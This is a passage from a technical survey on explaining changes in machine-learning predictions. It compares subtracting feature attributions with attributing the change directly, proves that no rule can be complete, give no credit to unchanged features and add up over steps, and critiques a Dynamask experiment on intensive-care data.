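Subtraction can fail even without interactions. Let f(x) = min(x, 1), which rises with x and levels off at 1. Sundararajan and colleagues use this function to argue against the plain gradient, and write it as a network with a single unit, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose an analyst explains it with gradient times input. This is a natural first choice because people who debug linear models routinely multiply each coefficient by the feature's value, and a network's gradient corresponds to the coefficient.

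When x moves from 0.5 to 2, the output rises from 0.5 to 1. The slope is 1 and the attribution is 0.5 at x = 0.5, and both are 0 at x = 2. Subtracting the attributions gives −0.5, although the output changed by +0.5, so the model's only feature appears to have lowered the output when it raised it.

The error arises because gradient times input is not complete. Integrated Gradients gives 0.5 and then 1, so the difference is the correct +0.5. Applying gradient times input to the wrapper also returns −0.5, because the method is linear in the model. Multiplying the slope by the change in x instead of by x itself also fails, giving 0 with the slope at the later input and 1.5 with the slope at the earlier one. Sun and Sundararajan find a similar error for the firm's spending, where multiplying each change by the slope at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, a total of 130.5 for an increase of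 86.

Subtracting attributions can mislead even where the function is not perfectly flat. The sigmoid function, which turns log-odds into a probability, flattens as the probability approaches 100%. When the log-odds rise from 1 to 4, the probability rises from 73% to 98%, but gradient times input falls from 0.20 to 0.07. The difference in attributions is therefore −0.13, even though the prediction rose. Explanations of a risk score that is approaching 100% are especially prone to this error.

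### Attributions turned into shares

Subtracting attributions can mislead even for a linear model if the attribution method is not linear in the model. Let f(x) = x₁ + x₂ move from (1, 1) to (3, 3), so that the output rises from 2 to 6. The attributions are (1, 1) and (3, 3), and subtracting them gives the correct (2, 2). But if the software divides each attribution by the total to report shares of the prediction, both attributions become (½, ½), and subtracting them gives zero for both features.

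Subtracting shares can also make a feature seem to have lowered the output when it did not. If the input moves from (1, 1) to (3, 1) instead, the shares go from (½, ½) to (¾, ¼). Subtraction gives +¼ and −¼, which suggests that x₂ lowered the output, although it contributed 1 both times. Each set of shares sums to one, so an increase in one share must be matched by an equal total decrease in the others.

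Kim and colleagues' objection applies in full here, and their wrapper helps. For the move from (1, 1) to (3, 3), it attributes −1 and −1 to the earlier values and 3 and 3 to the later ones. Adding the two entries for each feature and dividing by the total of 4 gives (½, ½), the correct shares of the rise. An analyst who has only the two sets of shares can get the same information by multiplying each set by its prediction minus the baseline output before subtracting. However, shares of a change are undefined when two changes cancel, as with the advertiser, because the total is zero.

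### Probability or log-odds

Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk from two yes-or-no features, x₁ for a fever and x₂ for low blood pressure. Its log-odds are −4 + 2x₁ + 2x₂. The patient has a fever at both measurements and develops low blood pressure between them, so the input goes from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and the risk rises from 12% to 50%. With neither sign, the risk would be 2%.

At the earlier time, the prediction is 10 points above the baseline, all due to the fever. At the later time, it is 48 points above the baseline, and the two features receive 24 each because the model treats them identically. Subtraction therefore attributes about 14 points of the change to the fever and 24 to the low blood pressure, while the direct attribution gives 0 and 38. On the log-odds scale, the attributions are (2, 0) at the earlier time and (2, 2) at the later time, so both methods give (0, 2).

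Many monitors use the probability only to decide whether to sound an alarm. If the alarm sounds at 50%, the output is 0 at the earlier time and 1 at the later one. Subtraction then attributes half of this change to each feature, while the direct attribution assigns all of it to the low blood pressure. For the same patient and model, subtraction therefore attributes to the unchanged fever none of the change in log-odds, 37% of the change in probability, and half of the change in the alarm output.

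*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) compares these three outputs for single predictions. It studies logit models, like the one above, and the related probit models, using an average over the data instead of a fixed baseline. On the log-odds scale, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, whatever the other features are. On the probability scale, it also depends on the other features' values and on how widely the features vary. The choice of output can change which feature matters most, and even whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. The paper does not study changes over time, but its formulas imply the result for the fever. An unchanged feature keeps the same Shapley value on the log-odds scale, but its Shapley value on the probability scale can change because another feature changed.

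Explaining log-odds may not suit every user. A rise of 2 in the log-odds takes a patient from 2% to 12%, or from 12% to 50%, and a doctor will not regard these as equal. Kim and colleagues define the change they want to explain as a difference in probability, which is what the user of a monitor sees. In a deep network, switching to log-odds removes only the interactions that the final sigmoid creates, and any interactions in the earlier layers remain. For some models, a different scale removes the interactions. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so explaining log(x₁x₂) against a baseline of ones would give x₂ an attribution of zero in the move from (1, 1) to (3, 1).

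In this example, the attribution on the differenced input identifies the right feature but gives the wrong amount. The differenced input is (0, 1), which represents a patient with low blood pressure and no fever, so the low blood pressure receives 0.10 instead of 0.38.

### Clock time or window position

With a sliding window, the result of subtraction also depends on whether the analyst matches readings by clock time or by position in the window. Suppose the earlier linear model, with weight 1 on the older reading and weight 2 on the newer, receives three consecutive measurements of 0, 5 and 0 instead of 4, 4 and 4. The first window, (0, 5), gives an output of 10, and the second, (5, 0), gives 5.

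If we match contributions by clock time, the measurement of 5 contributed 10 when it was the newest and contributes 5 now that it is older, a difference of −5. The other two measurements contribute nothing at either time. If we match contributions by window position, the older slot went from 0 to 5 and the newer slot from 10 to 0, so subtraction gives (5, −10). Both sets of differences add up to −5. The direct attribution also gives (5, −10), since it compares the windows slot by slot.

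A nurse would draw different conclusions from the two lists. If 0 is a normal reading, the list by position shows that the latest value has dropped back to normal, which lowered the output by 10, and that the high value is still in the record. The list by clock time shows that the high reading now counts for less because it has aged, and it attributes nothing to the new, normal reading. But only the list by clock time lets her trace a contribution to a particular measurement on the chart, which may be why Kim and colleagues chose it.

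Indexing by clock time also conflicts with the Dummy axiom of Budhathoki and colleagues. The measurement of 5 did not change, yet it receives the whole change in the prediction. One can satisfy the axiom by treating a reading's age as a separate input, since the age did change.

Missing data make the choice harder. Suppose the third measurement is missing and the software copies the last value forward. The later window is then (5, 5) and its output is 15, a rise of 5. By position, the older slot receives +5 and the newer slot receives 0. By clock time, the real measurement receives −5 and the copy receives +10. Kim and colleagues want explanations of changes to emphasize real observations over filled-in values, but here their clock-time indexing does the opposite. Adding the copy's contribution to that of the original measurement would give +5, which is easier to defend because both values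 come from one measurement.

Even without a time series, the direct attribution can depend just as much on how features are defined. Sun and Sundararajan describe an advertiser who pays for clicks on search pages and on other websites. The cost per click doubles from $1 to $2 on search pages and from $0.01 to $0.02 on other websites. The number of search clicks stays at 100, while the number of website clicks grows from 100 to 10,000. Spending rises by $299. If the two costs are separate features, their direct attributions total +$150.50. If the analyst first combines them into one average cost per click, that average falls from about 50 cents to 4 cents, and its attribution is about −$2,397. Sun and Sundararajan consider the separate calculation more meaningful because both prices rose.

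### Telling the failures apart

| Model and change | Change in output | Subtraction | Direct attribution | What causes the trouble | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂, (1, 1) to (3, 1) | +2 | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | Baseline, given an interaction | Baseline (0, 1) |
| x₁x₂, (1, 4) to (2, 2) | 0 | (0, 0) | (3, −3) | Baseline, given an interaction | Baseline (3, 0) |
| min(x, 1), 0.5 to 2 | +0.5 | −0.5 with gradient times input | +0.5 | Method is not complete | Integrated Gradients |
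| x₁ + x₂, (1, 1) to (3, 3) | +4 | (0, 0) with shares | (2, 2) | Method is not linear in the model | Undoing the division |
| Sigmoid, (1, 0) to (1, 1) | +0.38 | (0.14, 0.24) | (0, 0.38) | Output scale | Log-odds, or baseline (1, 0) |
| Window (0, 5) to (5, 0) | −5 | −5 by clock time, (5, −10) by position | (5, −10) by position | Indexing | Stating which indexing applies |

Only the failures of attribution on the differenced input come from the model alone, and no choice of baseline or complete attribution method can fix them in general. In the two products and the sigmoid, subtraction misleads only when there is both an interaction and an unsuitable baseline, so an analyst can fix the problem by addressing either one.

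Comparing the total with the change in output exposes the failures of gradient times input and the shares, but no others in the table. Looking for unchanged features with nonzero differences exposes the move from (1, 1) to (3, 1) and the sigmoid, but not the move from (1, 4) to (2, 2), where both features changed. Repeating the subtraction with a second baseline exposes all three of these cases. The baseline cancels for an additive model, so if the differences from a complete path method such as Integrated Gradients change with the baseline, the features interact on the chosen output scale. No calculation can settle the indexing, because it depends on whether the reader wants to know about measurements or positions in the window.

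## What no explanation of a change can satisfy at once

When the input to a product of two features moved from (1, 1) to (3, 1), subtracting the attributions credited a feature that had not changed, while attributing the difference directly did not. But direct attribution has a different weakness, which appears only when a change happens in several steps. No method can avoid both problems, because three reasonable requirements for an explanation contradict each other whenever features interact.

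### Three demands and a proof

Suppose a rule takes the model f, the earlier input x and the later input y, and returns a credit Dᵢ(x, y) for each feature i. We might demand:

- completeness: the credits sum to f(y) − f(x);
- no credit without change: if xᵢ = yᵢ, then Dᵢ(x, y) = 0;
- adding up over steps: Dᵢ(x, z) = Dᵢ(x, y) + Dᵢ(y, z) for every intermediate input y.

Christiansen (2021), in *On the decomposition of an insurer's profits and losses*, asks for the first two demands to be met when an insurer divides its profit among sources of risk such as mortality and investment returns. A complete division lets the insurer share the profit among several parties, and a risk factor with no new information since the last report should receive none of the profit. The third demand matters to anyone who reads explanations on more than one time scale. If a monitor explains the change in a patient's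 risk every hour, a doctor would expect the twelve explanations from a twelve-hour shift to sum to the explanation for the whole shift.

Only an additive model allows all three for every pair of inputs. To prove this, fix any input b and write Aᵢ(x) = Dᵢ(b, x) for the credit of feature i in the move from b to x. Adding up over steps means that Dᵢ(b, y) = Dᵢ(b, x) + Dᵢ(x, y), so

Dᵢ(x, y) = Aᵢ(y) − Aᵢ(x)

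Now take two inputs x and y that share the same value of feature i but may differ in everything else. Feature i gets no credit between them, so Aᵢ(x) = Aᵢ(y). Aᵢ therefore depends only on the value of feature i, and we can write it as hᵢ(xᵢ). Completeness for the move from b to x then gives

f(x) = f(b) + h₁(x₁) + … + hₙ(xₙ)

which is an additive model. The proof assumes nothing about smoothness or about how the rule computes its credits. Its first equation is also useful by itself: any rule whose credits add up over steps is a difference of attributions against a fixed baseline.

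The product f(x) = x₁x₂ shows where the conflict comes from. Raising x₁ from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the output when x₂ is 1, and adds 2 when x₂ is 2. Only x₁ changes in each case, so it must get all of the credit. On the way from (1, 1) to (2, 2), x₁ therefore gets a credit of 1 if it changes first and 2 if it changes second, and a single credit for the whole move cannot equal both.

For an additive model, the credits hᵢ(yᵢ) − hᵢ(xᵢ) meet all three demands. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020) prove in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* that these are the only possible credits under six axioms. The three demands are enough to guarantee this, because completeness fixes a feature's credit when only that feature changes, and any move can be broken into a series of such changes.

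Stern and Tettenhorst (2017), in *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game*, prove a version of the result for features that are either present or absent. Their features are players who join a coalition one at a time, and each player's credit is the value that player adds by joining. These credits add up over steps for every player only if each coalition earns what its members would earn separately. For other games, they keep completeness and adding up, and choose the credits closest, by least squares, to the value each player adds. Over the whole game, each player's credits sum to that player's Shapley value.

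In their example, player 1 owns a left glove, players 2 and 3 each own a right glove, and a pair sells for 1. When player 2 joins player 1, they can sell a pair, and player 2 gets 7/12. Player 1, who was already there, and player 3, who has not joined, get 5/24 each, so even the closest compromise credits players other than the one who joined. *Shapley Residuals* uses the same geometry to measure what the Shapley value misses about a model, which gives an analyst some idea of how far the model is from additive.

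### What each procedure gives up

In the table, the input to the product moves from (1, 1) to (2, 2), either in one step or one coordinate at a time. The output rises by 3. The baseline is zero, and Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley give the same attributions.

| Procedure | One step | Through (2, 1) | Through (1, 2) | Demand given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of attributions | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5) + (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) + (1, 1) | No credit without change |
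| Prediction-difference function, entries added | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5) + (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) + (1, 1) | No credit without change |
| Direct attribution | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) + (0, 2) | (0, 1) + (2, 0) | Adding up |
| Attribution on the differenced input | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) + (0, 0) | (0, 0) + (0, 0) | Completeness and adding up |

Over a single step, subtraction and the direct attribution both give (1.5, 1.5). Over two steps through (2, 1), subtraction gives the same total, but it assigns 0.5 to x₂ in the first step, although only x₁ changed. The direct attribution assigns credit only to the feature that changes in each step, but its total depends on the order of the changes. The total is (1, 2) if x₁ changes first and (2, 1) if x₂ changes first.

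We can also give up only completeness. If we always measure each feature's effect with the other feature held at 1, each feature's attribution is 1 by every route, and 1 of the 3 points remains unexplained.

For a product, Ward and colleagues show that the credits along two routes differ in proportion to the area between the routes. The two corner routes enclose a square of area 1, and the credits of x₁ along them differ by 1. Halving every movement would quarter this difference, so the direct attribution may nearly add up over a few small steps.

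The discrepancies can accumulate, though. Suppose a patient's readings go from (1, 1) to (2, 1), (2, 2), (1, 2) and back to (1, 1). The direct attributions for the four steps sum to −1 for x₁ and +1 for x₂, although the readings and the prediction have returned to their starting values. After ten such cycles the totals are −10 and +10. Subtraction gives zero for both features after every cycle.

Budhathoki and colleagues encountered the same problem in a setting where the model can change as well as the input. They treat the model as one more possible cause and average over the orders in which the causes could have changed. With one input and three points in time, they show that the credits for the change from the first time to the second, added to those for the change from the second to the third, do not generally equal the credits for the change from the first to the third.

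For instance, suppose a model multiplies its input by a coefficient. The coefficient doubles from 1 to 2, and later the input doubles from 1 to 2. Explaining each change separately credits the model with 1 and the input with 2. Comparing only the start and the end credits each with 1.5. These numbers match those for the product above because a changing coefficient behaves like a second feature.

Budhathoki and colleagues call this a paradox and explain that the single comparison leaves out hypothetical cases involving the intermediate state, such as the third model applied to the second input. By the proof above, any complete rule that gives no credit to unchanged causes must sometimes fail to add up, so the problem is not specific to the Shapley value. It can occur even when the model stays fixed, because two interacting features are enough.

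The choice of steps could have mattered in a study of earnings that followed 595 heads of US households from 1976 to 1982. The average logarithm of their earnings rose by about 9% over that period. The study attributed 76% of the growth to a change in how earnings depend on personal characteristics and 24% to changes in the characteristics themselves, mainly work experience. The data covered seven annual surveys, but the analysis compared only the first and the last. Explaining each of the six yearly changes separately and adding up the results could have divided the same growth differently.

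The direct attribution can also hide changes that cancel. In another paradox from the same paper, a coefficient and an input both go from +1 to −1, so their product, the output, stays at 1. If the coefficient changes first, its attribution is −2 and the input's is +2. If the input changes first, the signs are reversed. Averaging over the two orders gives each an attribution of zero, even though both changed.

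### The interaction term

Economists have met this conflict for decades when they decompose a change in wages, poverty or prices. With two factors, they measure the effect of changing each factor alone, and then look at what remains of the total change:

f(y₁, y₂) − f(y₁, x₂) − f(x₁, y₂) + f(x₁, x₂)

This remainder is the interaction term. For the product it is 1, because changing either feature alone adds 1 and changing both adds 3. A model is additive exactly when this term is zero for every pair of features, whatever values those and the other features take. Therefore, only the interaction term prevents an explanation from meeting all three demands.

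The one-at-a-time method reports the interaction term separately, so its credits do not sum to the change. Sequential methods assign the term to whichever factor changes last. *Sequential decompositions at their limit* (Junike, Stier and Christiansen, 2022) traces these methods back at least to the 1973 studies in which Oaxaca and Blinder decomposed wage gaps between groups. Averaging over all orders splits the term equally between the two factors, as the Shapley value does.

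How the interaction term is treated can matter even for a simple investment. Junike and colleagues follow one euro invested in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index from October 2021 to October 2022. The index fell by 17% in dollars while the dollar rose by 18% against the euro, so the investor lost about 2 cents (1.18 × 0.83 ≈ 0.98). Changing one factor at a time gives +18 cents for the currency and −17 cents for the index, which add up to a gain of 1 cent. The interaction term of −3 cents makes up the difference, and splitting it equally gives about +16.5 cents for the currency and −18.5 cents for the index.

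European insurers face this problem every year, because the Solvency II rules require them to attribute profits and losses to risk factors. Flaig and Junike (2023), in *Profit and loss attribution*, tested the methods on market data from 2003 to 2022. Changing one factor at a time could leave significant profits or losses unexplained, and the results of sequential updating depended significantly on the order of the factors. They recommend averaging over orders.

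An average is symmetric, but that does not mean it describes what happened. In *Clarifying Poverty Decomposition*, Muller (2008) treats decompositions over time as approximations to an integral along the path of change. He argues that many common methods, including the Shapley value, assign the remainder to the factors ad hoc.

Political scientists developed a method that comes close to the integral. Izzo (2019) recounts in *Explaining a prediction in some nonlinear models* that Denk and Finkel (1992) explained changes in the output of logit models with Taylor expansions, which approximate a curve from its slope and curvature at one point. They applied the method to presidential voting in a survey that questioned the same people in 1972 and 1976. A second-order expansion was accurate enough when a feature moved the log-odds by no more than 0.5. They advised dividing larger changes into steps.

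For example, when the patient with a fever developed low blood pressure, her log-odds rose from −2 to 0 and her risk from 12% to 50%, an increase of 38 percentage points. Multiplying the change in log-odds by the initial slope of risk against log-odds explains only 21 of those points. Splitting the change into four equal steps and recalculating the slope at the start of each explains 34, and the total approaches 38 as the steps get smaller.

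Izzo describes Integrated Gradients as a generalization of this stepwise method. With the earlier input as the baseline, it attributes the change directly. Taking more steps also gives the features more of the credit for the interaction term, which Denk and Finkel dropped from their second-order expansion. If the product's two inputs move from (1, 1) to (2, 2) in n equal steps along a straight line, the slopes account for 3 − 1/n of the total increase of 3, and the credits approach (1.5, 1.5) as n grows. But the split is equal because the path is straight, and the real features may have taken a different path.

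### Following the recorded history

The proof covers only rules that use the two endpoints alone. If a record shows what happened in between, an analyst can divide the history into small steps, attribute each step directly and sum the attributions. The result is complete, adds up over successive periods, and gives nothing to a feature that stayed constant throughout. SWING, which Kim and colleagues propose, similarly integrates along the observed history.

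In exchange, the credits depend on the route. Two patients can both go from (1, 1) to (2, 2) but get different explanations, (1, 2) and (2, 1), because their readings changed in a different order. That seems reasonable if we want to know how each patient got there, but less desirable if we only want to compare this morning with last night. A feature that rises and then returns to its starting value can also receive credit, as x₁ did in the round trip.

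The history also has to be detailed enough. Suppose both readings go from 1 to 2 between two hourly records. The credits are (1, 2) if the software logs x₁ a minute before x₂, and (2, 1) if it logs x₂ first. Christiansen therefore also requires stability, meaning that small delays in the data should change the credits only slightly. He proves that only the limit of sequential updating over ever shorter periods can satisfy completeness, no credit without change, and stability, provided that this limit exists and is itself stable.

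The proviso can fail. Junike and colleagues prove that the limit exists for any twice continuously differentiable function of the risk factors, but show that it is not stable for the product of two correlated Brownian motions, jagged random paths often used to model prices. On such paths, part of the interaction remains however short the periods are, and the order of updating still determines which factor it is attributed to. Simultaneous jumps cause the same problem, and a hospital record with one value per hour changes only in jumps.

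When the history is missing, the analyst has to assume a route. Sarpong and Commey point out that the axioms single out Integrated Gradients only after the class of methods and the path are fixed, so the axioms don't justify choosing a straight line. Ward and colleagues offer a more practical argument for the straight line. They trained a classifier on 600 points in two clusters along a diagonal, and both the straight line and the Shapley value's single-feature routes credited the two features about equally. After they added 200 training points scattered across the plane, the Shapley value credited the first feature up to six times as much as the second, while the straight-line credits stayed fairly stable. The single-feature routes pass through corners far from the clusters, where the model had little training data.

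Ward and colleagues also suggest choosing the most probable sequence of transitions between the endpoints. For a patient, such a route would avoid combinations of readings that a body hardly ever produces. But it would require a separate model of how patients change, and errors in that model would affect the explanation.

### An impossibility result for single predictions

A different conflict affects each attribution before any subtraction. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the output within each region is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, call an attribution method weakly dependent on the input if its attributions stay the same throughout a region. Their Proposition 1 states that no method can in general be both weakly dependent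 and complete, in the broad sense that the attributions and the input together determine the output. For n input features, the method gives n numbers, which are too few to specify a region's n weights and its constant.

Their example is a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at the input (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). So x₂ looks more important at (1.5, 1.5) and x₁ looks more important at (4, 4), although the same weights, 3 and 1, apply at both inputs.

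Despite this result, subtracting two attributions can still correctly explain a change in prediction. Here the difference is (7.5, 2.5), which is the weights 3 and 1 times the change of 2.5 in each feature. The constant cancels, as does the part of the path that lies in the other region. Anyone who instead compared the feature rankings in the two attributions would wrongly conclude that the model had shifted its reliance from x₂ to x₁. The plain gradient, which is weakly dependent, is (3, 1) at both inputs, so subtraction gives zero, as in the investment example.

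The conflict returns when the input crosses into another region, because the constant term changes too and some of the credits have to include that change. Srinivas and Fleuret propose attributing part of the output to the network's internal constants, called biases. This makes the total correct for each prediction, but subtracting one prediction's attributions from another's can still misattribute the change. For example, when x moves from 0.5 to 2 in the function that levels off, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the input's share falls from 0.5 to 0, the inner constant's share rises from −1 to 0, and the outer constant's share stays at 1. The differences sum to the correct +0.5, but the input, which raised the output, gets −0.5, and the inner constant, which never changed, gets +1.

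### Two questions about a change

In an additive model, "How did this feature's contribution change?" and "What did this feature contribute to the change?" have the same answer, which may be why people seldom distinguish the two questions.

One person in the earnings study, who held a white-collar job in both 1976 and 1982, illustrates the difference. The fitted coefficient for white-collar work fell from 0.43 to 0.26 between those years, so the job's contribution to the predicted logarithm of earnings, measured against a blue-collar baseline, fell by 0.17. But because the job stayed the same, it contributed nothing to the change in the prediction. Budhathoki and colleagues attribute the loss of 0.17 to the model. Both accounts of the job are true, and an economist studying the value of white-collar work would want to know that its contribution fell.

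Subtraction is a legitimate way to find out how a feature's contribution changed. The change is the later contribution minus the earlier one, and it can be nonzero even if the feature's value stayed the same. These changes also have to add up over time, as changes in a bank balance do, and by the first equation of the proof, only subtraction has this property. A hospital that tracks how many points of a patient's predicted risk depend on heart rate should therefore subtract, provided that the baseline and the explained class stay fixed and the separate attributions are sound.

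The wording of an explanation has to match the question it answers. A monitor that subtracts one attribution from another could correctly display "heart rate accounts for 10 points less of the risk than an hour ago", but not "heart rate lowered the risk by 10 points", because the heart rate may not have changed at all. A nurse who wants to know whether a blood pressure drug worked needs a direct attribution of the change in risk, or an integral along the recorded history.

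Even writers who insist on explaining the change itself can end up describing how contributions changed instead. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) concerns large language models whose behaviour shifts after an update. It calls for methods that explain the shift rather than each version of the model. But it describes such methods as showing how attribution moves between versions, which is a change in contributions.

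When features interact, each question also requires a choice that no axiom settles. The analyst must choose a baseline to measure how each feature's contribution changed, and a route between the two inputs to measure how much each feature contributed to the change. Kim and colleagues are right that subtraction can fail to explain what drove a change, but their wrapper fails in the same cases when used with Integrated Gradients. Neither method is invalid as an account of how contributions changed.

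## A direct test: subtracting Dynamask masks on intensive care data

Kim and colleagues reject subtraction and support this with one experiment on hospital data. They subtracted the Dynamask attributions of consecutive predictions and compared the result with a Dynamask attribution of the prediction-difference function. The proof that the two procedures agree does not apply to Dynamask, because it is not linear in the model.

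### How Dynamask fits a mask

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, designed Dynamask for models whose inputs are several variables measured over time. Its mask has one entry for each variable at each time step. The entry is near 1 if the prediction depends on that value and near 0 if the value hardly matters.

Dynamask finds these entries by altering the input and checking how the prediction responds. The mask controls how much each reading is altered. In one version, a reading x with mask entry m becomes

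m × x + (1 − m) × μ

where μ is the average of the same variable over the surrounding hours. If a patient's heart rate is 120 and the average is 90, the model receives 120 when m = 1, 105 when m = 0.5 and 90 when m = 0. Another version blurs each reading with its neighbours in time, over a wider span when the entry is lower.

An optimiser then adjusts the mask to minimise a weighted sum of three terms:

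- the error, which measures how far the prediction on the altered input is from the original one, as a squared difference for numerical outputs or a cross-entropy for class probabilities;
- the size penalty, which pushes the mask to mark a fraction a of the readings, chosen by the analyst;
- the smoothness penalty, which adds up the jumps between consecutive entries for the same variable.

Without the size penalty, a mask of all ones would be optimal, because it leaves the input unaltered. To compute the penalty, the software sorts the mask's entries in ascending order and adds up their squared differences from a list of zeros followed by ones, where a is the fraction of ones. For example, if a = ¼ and the entries are 0.1, 0.9, 0 and 0.2, the software compares (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9) with (0, 0, 0, 1), and the penalty is 0.06.

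Every mask entry starts at 0.5. The weight of the size penalty typically grows a thousandfold over about 1,000 steps. The early steps therefore mainly raise the entries for readings that matter to the prediction, and the later steps push all entries towards 0 or 1, so the final mask is almost binary.

In their own test on MIMIC-III, Crabbé and van der Schaar reversed the error term so that the mask marks the readings whose alteration changes the prediction most. They marked 10% of 1,488 readings (31 variables over 48 hours) and left out the smoothness penalty. Replacing the marked readings with their averages over time changed a mortality model's predictions more than replacing the readings selected by rival methods. Dynamask can therefore work well on single predictions, so if subtracting two masks fails, the separate masks were not necessarily poor.

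### Why subtracting masks loses information

A mask cannot reverse its sign when the model's output does, so it cannot be a linear function of the model. The size penalty also breaks linearity, because it limits how many readings the mask can mark. Suppose three readings all equal 1, altering a reading sets it to 0, and the mask can mark only one of them. For the model 3x₁ + 2x₂, the best mask marks x₁. For 2x₂ + 3x₃, it marks x₃. For their sum, 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₃, it marks x₂, which neither of the other masks marked. All three models are linear in their inputs, so the nonlinearity comes entirely from the masking method.

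Subtracting two masks can therefore hide the reading that caused a change. Suppose a high lactate level, measured at 3 p.m., adds 30 points to a patient's predicted risk at 4 p.m. but only 10 points at 5 p.m., because the model gives less weight to older readings. No other reading has an effect. Both masks give the lactate reading a 1, so the difference between them is zero for that reading, although it accounts for the whole 20-point fall. Altering the reading changes the output of the prediction-difference function from −20 points to 0, so a mask fitted to that function would mark the reading.

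A difference of zero would have been correct if the lactate level had added 30 points both times. But a nearly binary mask cannot show whether an effect stayed constant, shrank, grew or changed sign.

Subtracting masks can also miss a new influence. If the output changes from 5x₁ to 5x₁ + 3x₂ and the mask can select only one reading, it selects x₁ both times. The subtraction then gives zero for x₂, even though x₂ caused the entire change.

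The differences do not add up to the change in prediction either. If both masks mark 10% of the readings, the differences sum to about zero whether the risk rose by 1 point or by 50. Analysts can instead tune the fraction separately for each prediction, as *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) describes. But if the fraction is 10% for the first prediction and 15% for the second, many readings will seem to have gained importance only because the second mask marks more of them.

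### The removal test

Kim and colleagues ran their comparison on a benchmark for predicting decompensation, defined here as an intensive-care patient's death within the next 24 hours. The model is an LSTM that reads 48-hour windows. Only about 2.5% of the benchmark's 2.5 million windows are followed by a death within 24 hours. Each explanation covers the change between two adjacent time steps.

Nobody knows the true contributions in such a network, so the test evaluates an explanation indirectly. It removes the 50 top-ranked readings, about 3% of the record, one by one and recalculates the change in prediction, g, after each removal. If these readings are responsible for the change, g should move a lot.

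The software removes a reading by overwriting it with the previous value of the same variable, which is known as forward-filling. Kim and colleagues compared this with two common alternatives, using a generative model's error to measure how unrealistic the altered records were. The error was 0.840 when they replaced readings with zeros, 0.222 with averages and 0.093 with previous values. However, if a value is already a copy of the one before it, forward-filling changes nothing, however much the model relies on that value.

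The cumulative prediction difference, or CPD, adds up the movements of g. If gₖ is the value after k removals, then

CPD(K) = |g₀ − g₁| + |g₁ − g₂| + … + |gₖ₋₁ − gₖ|, with k = K in the last term

When g has one output per class, CPD also sums the movements across classes. If g goes from 10 points to 6 and then to 7, CPD is 4 + 1 = 5, although the net movement is 3. CPD comes from TIMING, which removes readings one at a time because removing them together would let opposing effects partly cancel.

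CPD does not depend on whether the most influential readings come early or late among the 50. The area under the prediction difference, AUPD, does, because it averages CPD over all the steps:

AUPD(K) = (1/2K) × Σ over k from 1 to K of [CPD(k) + CPD(k − 1)]

If two removals move g by 4 points and then by 1, AUPD is (4 + 0 + 5 + 4)/4 = 3.25. Reversing the order of the two changes lowers AUPD to 1.75 but leaves CPD at 5.

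The correlation score also depends on the sizes of the attributions. It measures how closely the attributions of the 50 highest-ranked and 50 lowest-ranked readings correlate with the absolute change in g that each removal causes. A score of 1 would mean that the changes rise exactly linearly with the attributions, and 0 would mean that there is no linear relation.

### The scores

| Procedure | CPD × 1,000 | AUPD × 1,000 | Correlation |
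|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of two masks | 0.14 | 0.12 | −0.19 |
| Mask fitted to the prediction-difference function | 11.72 | 7.56 | 0.04 |

These are averages over five runs, with standard errors of at most 0.08. Removing the 50 readings that subtraction ranked highest moved g by a total of 0.00014, or 0.014 percentage points. Removing the 50 that the adapted mask ranked highest moved it about 84 times as much.

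The negative correlation means that readings with higher scores after subtraction tended to have smaller effects. Cancellation could produce this pattern. Kim and colleagues take the absolute values of signed attributions in their main experiments. If they did the same with the subtracted masks, a reading that both masks marked would tie for last place with readings that neither marked, even if its effect on the prediction had changed a lot.

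Cancellation may not explain all of the poor CPD, however. When masks are matched by clock time, the 32 newest readings have no earlier entries to subtract, so any that the later mask marks should rank near the top. Crabbé and van der Schaar noticed that Dynamask's masks concentrate on late readings in intensive care data, which they put down to the short memory of recurrent networks. Removing such readings should change the prediction noticeably. Perhaps many of them were copies of earlier values, or perhaps the masks were matched by position in the window, in which case the newest readings could cancel too. Counting how many top-ranked readings were new, copied or tied would help decide between these explanations.

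### How much weight the result can bear

The gap between the two procedures is far too large to be noise, but the adapted mask is a weak standard of comparison. Its entries have almost no linear relation to the effects of removing the readings (correlation 0.04). In their main results, Kim and colleagues also removed the 50 readings that the adapted mask ranked lowest. This moved g by 53.07 on the same scale, more than four times as much as removing the 50 ranked highest. The same reversal occurs for the other 13 existing methods they adapted, and it is even stronger for LIME and FIT, so part of it may come from the removal procedure. The comparison does not include a random ranking, which would have shown how much g moves when the explanation contains no information.

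The averages also give little information about the changes that would concern a doctor. Kim and colleagues report the CPD of Integrated Gradients separately for pairs of predictions that differ by at least 10 percentage points (281.32) and for all other pairs (11.44). The overall average is 13.42, so only about 0.7% of the pairs are in the first group. The Dynamask scores must therefore come mostly from hours when the predicted risk barely changed, and Kim and colleagues report no separate Dynamask result for large changes.

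Both sets of attributions are scored on the prediction-difference function, but only the adapted mask was fitted to it. This is reasonable if the aim is to find which readings contributed to the change, but the difference of two masks more naturally shows which readings became more or less important. One could test how well it does so by removing each reading from both windows, measuring its effect on each prediction separately, and checking whether the mask difference matches the difference between the two effects. Kim and colleagues did not run this test, and a nearly binary mask would probably do poorly on it, since such a mask cannot show a change in the size of an effect.

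The description of the adaptation also does not make clear which error term was used. Dynamask normally uses cross-entropy for classifiers, which requires the logarithm of a probability, but a difference between two probabilities can be negative and then has no logarithm. A squared error would avoid the problem, but Kim and colleagues list Dynamask among the methods that need no modification and do not mention changing the error term.

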